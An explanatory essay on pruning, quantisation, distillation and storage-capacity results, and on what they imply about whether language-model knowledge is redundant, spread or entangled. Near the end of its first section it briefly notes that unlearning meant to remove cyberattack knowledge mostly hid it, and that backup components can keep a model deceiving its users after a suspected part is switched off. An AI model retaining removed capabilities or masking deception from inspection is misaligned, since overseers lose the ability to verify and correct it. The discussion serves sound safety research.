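# What pruning, distillation and sparsity results imply about how distributed model knowledge is

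## Pruning, quantisation, distillation and the meanings of "distributed"

A large language model predicts text, and almost everything it can do comes from billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on examples. Engineers often delete a large share of those numbers, or store them less precisely, to save memory and money, and the model still works. Researchers have inferred that a model's knowledge must be "distributed" if half of the network can be removed without visible harm. People use "distributed" for several different arrangements, and which one a model has affects what happens when someone tries to remove one piece of knowledge. Developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, so the difference matters for AI safety as well as engineering.

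### The parts of a language model

Researchers call the numbers weights, or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity inside the network influences another. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has about 8 billion of them.

The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It contains a few dozen attention heads, each with its own weights and its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. The other part, the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token by itself. Both parts add their results to the token's list and leave what was already there in place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026),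 in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the step as a sum:

output of layer = input + attention term + MLP term

The running total is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so if one layer is missing, the next still receives a usable total. This helps explain why whole layers can sometimes be removed.

Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers. One vector detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the strength of the response is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies the other vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing, so deleting a neuron is the same as fixing its activation at 0 for every input.

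### Three ways to shrink a model

Pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or layers from a trained network, usually by setting them to zero. Sparsity is the share removed. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) switch off one component at a time, measure how much the loss (the model's prediction error) changes on the relevant text, and prune the components with the smallest effect first. This takes too long for large models, so practical algorithms estimate the effect instead.

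Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the engineer picks 16 evenly spaced levels for a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fill about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. Quantisation adds a small error to nearly every weight, whereas pruning removes some components entirely.

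Distillation trains a new model, the student, to match the predictions of the original model, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities come close. Michaud and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice. For one position, it is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and it is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

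These methods give different kinds of evidence. Pruning bears most directly on location, since the experimenter knows which components are missing. Quantisation tests how precisely the weights must be set for the knowledge to survive. A distilled student has its own weights, usually fewer than the teacher's. If it does well, a smaller network can reproduce the teacher's behaviour, but this doesn't directly show where in the teacher the knowledge was stored or how much room it took up.

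### Redundancy, spread and entanglement

The idea of distributed knowledge is older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, the most straightforward scheme, which uses "one computing element for each entity". Distributed representation has been harder to define. *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on cognitive science, follows the philosopher Tim van Gelder in separating representations that use many units for each item from those that use the same units for many items, and adds that such sharing comes in degrees. Arguments from compression also involve spare capacity. A person who calls a model's knowledge distributed may therefore mean spread, entanglement or redundancy, and each has different consequences for removing a single fact.

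Redundancy means that a model has spare capacity or stores the same fact more than once, so some parts can be removed without loss. Deleting an unused part removes no knowledge. If a fact is stored in several places, deleting one copy leaves it available, so anyone who wants to erase the fact has to find every copy.

Spread is the number of components that one fact depends on. A widely spread fact takes longer to trace, but it isn't necessarily hard to destroy. For example, a fact that needs all twenty of its neurons is lost if any one of them fails. According to the LibreTexts chapter, representations over many units resist damage. That is true only if the fact can survive the loss of some of those units, which requires redundancy as well as spread.

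Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge use the same weights or internal representations. When two skills are entangled, pruning one can damage the other. Michaud and colleagues encountered this problem in small networks they had trained on two families of puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s. They tried to keep the network's skill at one family and prune away its skill at the other. Often, even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little training could bring back some of the unwanted one. In other networks, the same procedure removed it robustly. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training, so architecture and data alone do not determine entanglement.

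### Eight neurons and four facts

Imagine three models, each with eight neurons that store four facts. In model A, each fact has one neuron of its own, and the other four neurons are idle. In model B, each fact has two neurons of its own, and either is enough to recall it. In model C, every fact is stored across all eight neurons, and the model recalls all four facts as long as any five neurons remain.

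Deleting three neurons at random removes an average of 1.5 facts from model A, because each of the four facts has a 3 in 8 chance of losing its neuron (4 × 3/8). Model B loses a fact only if both copies are deleted. Of the 56 ways to pick three neurons out of eight, 6 include both copies of a given fact, so the average loss is 4 × 6/56, or about 0.43 facts. Model C loses nothing because it still has the five neurons it needs. A fourth deletion raises the average loss to 2 facts in A and 0.86 in B (4 × 15/70), and C loses everything.

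| | Model A: one neuron per fact, four idle | Model B: two copies of each fact | Model C: every fact over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts lost, three random deletions | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Facts lost, four random deletions | 2 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Facts lost, three well-chosen deletions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts lost, four well-chosen deletions | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Deletions needed to remove fact 1 alone | 1 | 2 | impossible |

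Pruning by importance gives different results, because it removes the neurons that matter least. In model A these are the four idle neurons, and in model B they are the neurons holding one copy of each fact, so either model can lose half its neurons and still recall every fact. All three models keep a perfect score for up to three deletions. Over that range, a plot of facts recalled against neurons removed is the same flat line for a model with purely local storage, one with duplicates and one with complete entanglement. One cannot infer from a flat pruning curve alone which kind of storage a model has.

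The curve is no guide to removing fact 1 either. Model A needs one deletion and model B two. In model C, up to three deletions leave fact 1 intact and a fourth takes the other facts with it. (This holds for deleting whole neurons. Someone who could adjust the weights inside each neuron might weaken fact 1 and spare the rest, which is what editing and unlearning methods attempt.)

Switching off neurons one at a time, the usual way to look for a fact, works well in model A but fails in B and C, where deleting any one neuron does no harm and so every neuron looks unnecessary. An engineer who ranked model B's neurons this way, and did not measure again after each deletion, could easily delete both copies of the same fact, thinking both were spare.

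Random deletion distinguishes the models better. Model A declines in proportion to the damage, B declines more slowly at first, and C stays steady and then collapses. Real experiments are seldom this clear, because engineers often retrain a pruned model to repair it. Michaud and colleagues pruned neurons from Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller Meta model, and then trained it further on Python code. After a moderate amount of this training, random pruning did about as well as pruning the neurons that had scored lowest for importance. They take this as a sign that there is no separate set of "Python neurons", at least none that their scores could identify. The result could also have a simpler explanation, that retraining rebuilds much of what pruning destroyed and so hides the difference between good and bad choices of neurons.

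Model C combines spread with entanglement, but a small change to model B separates the two. If each fact needed both of its neurons, storage would be as spread out as before and facts would still share no neurons, but three random deletions would destroy 2.57 facts on average, more than in model A. A single deletion would be enough to remove fact 1 without affecting the others. Spread without redundancy therefore makes a network fragile and its facts easy to remove.

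### Superposition and neurons with several jobs

One reason a network might put unrelated facts into the same neurons, as in Model C, is lack of room. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with the convenient case of an image classifier in which each neuron fires for one feature of the picture, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A network that has to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions cannot give each feature its own neuron, but it can give the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

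In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular, but five features can share the plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction is about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), even though the neighbouring feature is absent. Along the other two directions the reading is −0.81, which a neuron that ignores negative values discards. An error of 0.31 does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but the errors add up if they often do. Superposition therefore suits large numbers of rare features, and many facts about the world are of that kind.

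*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two ways of sharing neurons, superposition and composition, using coloured shapes as the example. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one per combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square". The densest code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have 16 states, but then no neuron has a meaning of its own. Deleting the "red" neuron from the compositional code affects only the representation of red things, while deleting a neuron from the dense code affects combinations with nothing in common. Collateral damage from removing knowledge is therefore easier to foresee in the compositional code, because it falls on related things.

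Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would a simple rotation. Two features can lie diagonally across two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The two ideas need separate treatment, as the title of the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates.

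Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main examples, including the network with the cat-and-car neuron, and blamed the apparent muddle on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

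Facts are less entangled when each neuron has a single clear meaning, but one such neuron can still serve unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet one of their examples, a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about John the Evangelist. Deleting that neuron to make the model forget the hacking tool would also disturb its knowledge of the Bible.

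In the same debate, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. This is not a pruning result, because the set of weak neurons changes with the input. A neuron that is weak for one sentence may be essential for the next, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons could be deleted permanently.

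*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9% allowance to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to predict a token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so there are more to examine. Predicting a token takes grammar and context as well as facts, so these counts do not measure how widely any single fact is spread.

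### Where real models fall

Real models match none of the three imaginary ones, but different experiments find traces of each. Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as one about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They passed the representation of the name through only some of the layers, and filled in the skipped ones with data from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need the skipped layers to recall the fact. The facts were spread over several layers. The shortest routes they found averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial representation of the name as a step, and many skipped layers in between. They also found a second route in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in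 Qwen, usually longer and deeper in the network, which points to redundancy.

The second route is not quite the spare copy of model B, because the two routes had to differ but could share layers. It is also unclear whether the model uses the second route when nobody interferes with it. However, the search was not exhaustive, and Hochman and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives evidence that storage specific to one kind of task is common for facts learned in pretraining. A model that can no longer recall a fact when asked one form of question may therefore still recall it when asked another.

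Yona and colleagues come closest to finding model A. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about it, then multiplied that neuron's activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The chosen neuron passed their tests for this kind of selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. They also tested the reverse, replacing the name with an X and activating the entity's neuron. This recovered a correct answer in 63.3% of the test questions that the model could answer when given the name, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

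These results call for some caution, because reversing an activation is harsher than pruning, which only sets it to zero, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. Yona and colleagues see the neurons as giving access to "distributed factual circuits", so an entity's neuron may be where the lookup starts rather than where the facts are stored. In their list, Japan and the Empire of Japan share one neuron, which is a mild case of entanglement between closely related entities.

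Researchers who study brain injury have argued for decades over the same question, whether damage that removes one ability shows that the ability had its own location. According to the LibreTexts chapter, the psychologist Martha Farah concluded that it does not, because local damage to distributed networks she built produced selective losses. In response, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and deleted the units one at a time. Deleting units with more local functions caused larger and more specific losses. A selective loss is therefore some evidence of local storage, and stronger evidence when someone has also worked out what the missing part did.

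Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. On this account, a fact is spread across many neurons but still traceable.

How a model stores dangerous knowledge determines what successful removal would look like. If the knowledge resembles model B, a developer can delete one copy, see the test score drop on one style of question, and ship a model that still holds the other copy. Something like this may already be happening. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had gone through unlearning, in this case training meant to remove knowledge about cyberattacks and keep the rest. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. If the knowledge resembles model C, the developer has to choose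 between leaving it in and damaging the model's legitimate abilities.

Inspection runs into the same difficulty. To find which components make a model deceive its users, for example, a researcher will switch off a candidate and check whether the deception stops. Hochman and colleagues point to earlier work in which backup attention heads took over when the main ones failed. In such a model the deception continues, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the component was not producing it.

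## Theory and synthetic facts: how much a model can store

A model can keep spare copies of its facts only if it has room for them. Researchers cannot easily measure that room in a model trained on web pages, because they don't know how much information the pages contain. They can measure it by training a small model only on facts they made up.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses a program that generates biographies of imaginary people. For each person, the program picks a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender at random from fixed lists. A model trained on these biographies cannot work out one of these facts from another, so it has to store them all. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice among 200 cities carries log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The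 six attributes come to 47.6 bits per person.

The number of bits the model has learned depends on the probability it gives to the right answer. A model that knows nothing gives the correct city a probability of 1/200 and earns no credit. If it gives the correct city 1/4, it has in effect narrowed 200 candidates down to 4, and earns 7.6 − 2 = 5.6 bits. The full formula adds this up over everybody and divides by the size of the model:

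bits per weight = N × (log₂ N₀ − L_name + log₂ S₀ − L_attributes) / P

Here N is the number of people, P the number of weights, N₀ the number of names the program can produce (160 million), and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. Each L is a loss in bits, the average over people of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Names have their own term because the model must also learn which of the possible names occur. For a million people this adds at most log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per person, so their biographies hold about 55 million bits in all.

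Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on facts about invented people, showing them each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. At every size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to learn less than 1.8 bits per weight recalled almost everything. When models saw each fact only 100 times, the most they stored fell to about 1 bit per weight. The models could use most of the knowledge as well as recite it. After some training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

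Models built without MLP blocks stored as much per weight as ordinary ones after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can hold facts too. Mixture-of-experts models used only 8.8% of their weights for any one token, but counting all their weights, they stored only 1.3 times less per weight than ordinary models.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, with no pattern to learn. They calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions saved in encoding the strings, and counted that saving as memorised information. Then they enlarged the dataset until the saving stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits,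 equivalent to about 36,000 strings. The average over all their models was 3.5 bits per weight, and their headline estimate for this family of models is 3.6.

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 seems to come from how the bits are counted. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained small models on invented biographies and scored the same models both ways. At 16 bits, the compression method gave between 1.55 and 2.13 times as many bits as the biography formula, a range that includes 1.8, the ratio of the two published figures. The biography formula counts only the name and the six attributes, while the compression method counts anything that makes text about people in the training data easier to predict than text about new people. Paudel and Sheshappanavar have not worked out what the extra information is.

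Morris and colleagues also trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so each string in a dataset of 100,000 would appear about 20,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments.

Other measurements from 2026 also depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data approach with another family of small models and reached only 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to Qwen2.5-1.5B and stored at least 2.00 bits per new weight. These are the amounts that training achieved, and better training might store more. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) adds that the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures apply to well-trained models at particular dataset sizes. A range of roughly 1 to 4 bits per weight is safer to rely on than either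 figure alone.

### Two gigabytes of facts in sixteen gigabytes of weights

At 2 bits of knowledge per weight, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. That is an eighth of the 16 gigabytes the weights take up at 16 bits each, which suggests that quantisation could shrink them a lot without losing that knowledge.

An average of 2 bits per weight could mean that every weight carries 2 bits, or that one-eighth of the weights carry 16 bits each and the rest are idle. In the first case, the spare capacity is in the precision of the weights, not their number. Storing all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits takes 8 gigabytes. Deleting half of them and storing the rest at 16 bits takes the same space, ignoring what is needed to record which weights remain. At 2 bits per weight, the first version can still hold 2 gigabytes of facts and the second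 only 1.

The number of bits a model stores also limits how far its weights can be compressed without losing information. Ternary quantisation restricts each weight to three values (−1, 0 and 1, times a scaling factor). A ternary weight can carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so 8 billion of them hold at most 12.7 billion bits. A model that stored 16 billion bits would therefore lose at least a fifth of them, whatever the method. A model filled to a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight would lose information even with 3-bit weights.

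Compression to a size above the floor can succeed, but isn't guaranteed to. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models to 8 bits with no visible loss of capacity. At 4 bits, capacity dropped to about 0.7 bits per weight, although 4 bits is twice the space the facts should need. Paudel and Sheshappanavar separated two possible reasons for this drop by also training models at low precision from the start. The table gives their results in bits per weight for a model with 27 million weights. For the last column, they kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) high until the final tenth of training.

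| Precision of weights | Rounded after training | Trained at this precision, usual schedule | Trained at this precision, late slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 to 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A model trained with four-bit weights holds most of the knowledge, so weights of that precision can evidently store that much. Rounding a trained 16-bit model to four bits fails because training left its weights at values that four bits can't represent accurately enough. The damage from quantisation therefore depends partly on how training arranged the weights, and changing the training schedule alone can alter it.

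The low scores can understate what a model knows, because the formula subtracts credit for confident mistakes. A score of zero means that this penalty is at least as large as the credit for what the model still knows. In the ternary models trained on the usual schedule, measured capacity rose and then collapsed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to one item, the month of birth, which the models had never learned and became confidently wrong about. The models' other predictions hardly changed. It is unclear why 4-bit rounding did so much more harm here than in the earlier experiments. One difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li report the best result across many models, whereas this model had more to learn than it could hold.

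### What superposition theory predicts about compression

Counting bits gives no account of how facts share weights. Superposition theory does, for an idealised layer with m dimensions and d features. Each feature i has a direction w_i of length 1, and the layer's state is the sum of the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength f. Reading along the direction of feature i gives

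reading of i = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) × f_j, summed over all other features j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. The product w_i · w_j is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of features. When features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap is therefore at least about 1/m, and halving the number of dimensions doubles this minimum.

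A small example shows what deleting a dimension does. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. When only one feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative and drop out, as in the five-feature example, so the layer reads each feature perfectly. If the first feature points along neuron 1, deleting neuron 2 reduces the three directions to 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which makes the second and third features impossible to tell apart. Deleting neuron 1 instead removes the first feature but leaves the other two distinct. The layer therefore needs both neurons, and the kind of damage depends on which one is deleted.

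In a large layer the damage can stay hidden for longer. A layer might store 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, with 40 of them present at strength 1 at any time and overlaps that behave like random numbers. The typical error in a reading would then be √(40/4,000), or 0.10. If the next layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, errors of this size push any absent feature over the threshold on only about one input in 35. With 2,000 dimensions the typical error is 0.14, and about 20 absent features cross the threshold on every input. With 1,000 dimensions it is 0.20, and about 600 do. Interference grows smoothly, while mistakes go from almost none to overwhelming. The layer would therefore behave like the imaginary model C, steady at first and then collapsing, because its only spare capacity is a margin for error.

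Some evidence suggests that real models operate in this regime. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in simulations that when a layer represents all its features with overlaps, the loss is inversely proportional to the layer's width. Four families of open language models fit this pattern. In the simulations, more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, so rare ones probably degrade first when space runs short. The paper compares models trained separately at different widths. Pruning a trained model to a smaller width should do more harm than training at that width, at least before any retraining, because the remaining dimensions hold an arrangement learned for a wider layer.

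The formula treats overlap as noise, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that features that tend to occur together can be arranged so that their interference strengthens the signal. The formula also describes the removal of whole dimensions, whereas deleting scattered weights leaves every dimension in place and changes how the network computes with them.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on computation that applies to pruning, quantisation and distillation. A compressed network described by B bits has at most 2^B different settings, so it cannot carry out more than 2^B different tasks. For example, each way of reordering a list of features is a separate task. A list of 1,000 features has 1,000! possible orders, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530, so a network that can be set to produce any of them needs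 at least 534 weights of 16 bits, or 2,133 weights of 4 bits. In general, the number of weights must grow slightly faster than the number of features the network computes. Representing features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer may therefore be able to represent many more features even when the network has little capacity left to compute with them.

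### What a pruning result can measure

These results put a limit on what anyone can infer from pruning. Take a model with P weights that can hold c bits each, and suppose it stores K bits. After someone removes a share s of the weights, the rest can hold c(1 − s)P. The model must lose something once K is larger than that, which happens when

s > 1 − K/(cP)

K/(cP) is how full the model is. With 8 billion weights and c = 2, a model that stores 16 billion bits is full and loses knowledge as soon as any weights go. One that stores 4 billion bits is a quarter full, and could in principle lose up to 75% of its weights unharmed. (The "must" is only as firm as the value of c, which comes from experiments. A 16-bit weight could in theory hold 16 bits.)

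By the same inequality, a model that loses nothing when half its weights are pruned was using at most half of its capacity. Prunability therefore mainly measures redundancy. It doesn't directly measure how widely knowledge is spread, because K is a total and doesn't depend on how many weights each fact uses. If light pruning damages a model, the model may have been full, or it may have had plenty of spare capacity that the pruning method failed to exploit.

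Paudel and Sheshappanavar partly tested the role of fullness by training models with 27 million and 47 million weights on the same 371,000 biographies. The ternary version of the smaller model stored 49% as much as its 16-bit version, while the ternary version of the larger one stored 78% as much. Low precision therefore reduced storage by a smaller share in the model with more spare capacity. However, the ternary models were ternary throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show how much a finished model would retain after compression.

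Measuring how distributed a model's knowledge is requires looking at how damage affects individual facts. Suppose a full model loses 10% of its bits. If each person's biography had its own weights, the model would lose 10% of the biographies and keep the rest intact. If every biography were spread evenly over all the weights, each would lose 4.8 of its 47.6 bits, which would leave about 27 equally likely versions of each person. A test that counts perfect biographies would give 90% in the first case and about 4% in the second, even though the loss in bits is the same.

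Allen-Zhu and Li made a rough attempt at this kind of test. If each layer of a 12-layer model stored a separate, equal share of the facts, removing the last layer would leave 11/12 of them, or 92%. They report that in models close to full capacity, removing the last layer can leave much less. They compare the storage to a safe with a combination lock and call it "not-so-redundant". The finding suggests that facts depend on several layers at once, but they published no figures for it. The last layer might also matter for retrieving facts rather than storing them, although they trained a probe to look for the facts that remained, which should reduce that problem.

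### From invented facts to web text

These figures come from models much smaller than those people use. The largest model in the biography experiments had about half a billion weights, and Morris and colleagues used models with at most 20 million for random strings. Capacity grew in proportion to size over these ranges, and the adapter result suggests that weights added to a web-trained model can hold a similar amount. However, a large model may need fewer than a thousand exposures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a sequence, and that models get faster at memorising with practice, even on random data.

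Web text is also uneven. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by drawing seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without these junk biographies. It also learned almost nothing about the other people, so the junk had slowed learning without filling the model up. Adding a marker similar to a website's name to the start of each useful passage reduced the shortfall to a factor of two. These results suggest that a web-trained model could be far from full and easy to prune.

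Morris and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. They estimate that an 8-billion-weight model can memorise 3.6 gigabytes and is trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. When they trained small models on more web text than the models could hold, the models retained less about particular passages and learned more general patterns. A model like Llama 3.1 8B may be nearly full, but partly with grammar and skills that a count of facts would miss. Neither experiment establishes how full such a model is, so the inequality above cannot predict how far it can be pruned.

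*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the capacity figures in reverse, to estimate how many weights a closed model has from the facts it stores. These estimates assume that models from different developers use about the same fraction of their capacity.

Real facts are also related to one another, unlike those in random biographies. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a damaged model can sometimes correctly guess a fact it no longer stores. Facts that follow from others also take fewer bits to store. Isolated, rarely mentioned facts are most like the invented ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) argues that rare words have little redundancy because models seldom see them in training, and reports that small models under heavy quantisation still write rare words they can no longer define.

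## Compression experiments: how much of a trained model can go

Capacity figures cannot predict how far a web-trained model will shrink, so engineers find the limit by removing part of a model, measuring the damage, and removing more. They usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

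### Deleting individual weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, deletes the weights closest to zero. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) made it famous. The experimenters trained a small network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained it again. The sparse networks, which they called winning tickets, often learned as well as the full ones, and sometimes faster. This result concerns how few weights a network needs to learn. It has little bearing on where a trained network keeps its knowledge, because resetting the weights erases that knowledge. The procedure also takes several full training runs, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the method's open problems.

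For large models, researchers turned to one-shot pruning, which deletes weights from a finished model without retraining. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that with one-shot magnitude pruning, OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights, stayed accurate only up to about 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. The threshold varies between models. According to a summary in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) could delete 30–50% of the weights of pretrained models this way before performance fell sharply.

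Magnitude is a poor guide because the effect of a weight also depends on the size of its input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda that takes both into account:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token in a sample of text. Suppose an output has two inputs. Weight A is 0.2 and its input has size 50, so its score is 10. Weight B is 0.8 and its input has size 5, so its score is 4. Magnitude pruning would delete A, but Wanda deletes B, which contributes less to the output. Such cases matter because, in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few inputs are around 100 times larger than the rest.

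Wanda prunes a model one layer at a time, from first to last, using only 128 passages of web text. In each layer, it scores the weights, ranks those feeding each output separately, and deletes the lowest-scoring half of each group (for 50% sparsity). It then runs the text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next. At 50% sparsity, ranking the weights separately for each output gives LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 7.95 when all the weights in a layer are ranked together.

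SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, also corrects the weights that remain. For each layer, it tries to keep the outputs on the sample text as close as possible to the original ones. Deleting weight w_m, and then adjusting the others in the best possible way, adds this much squared error:

ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

H is a matrix that records how large the layer's inputs are and how strongly they vary together, and [H⁻¹]_mm is a diagonal entry of its inverse. It is large when input m can be predicted from the other inputs, in which case deleting its weight adds little error. For example, if two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5, SparseGPT can delete the 0.3 and raise the 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the output. SparseGPT moves through the weight matrix column by column, and after each deletion it adjusts the weights in the columns it has not yet reached.

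Because of this correction, a weight's removal by SparseGPT does not show that it stored nothing. The 0.3 in the example was useful, and its contribution survives in another weight. Wanda gives clearer evidence because it leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and at 50% sparsity it performs about as well as SparseGPT. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for two LLaMA models, with accuracy averaged over seven standard tests.

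| | Perplexity, 7B | Perplexity, 65B | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.68 | 3.56 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 17.29 | 5.90 | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| Wanda, 50% | 7.26 | 4.57 | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 7.22 | 4.57 | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 11.53 | 6.25 | 48.5% | 62.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 11.00 | 6.28 | 50.6% | 62.6% |

Pruning half of the larger model's weights with Wanda lowers its accuracy by only 0.3 points but raises its perplexity by 28%. Those weights would seem unnecessary if accuracy were the only measure.

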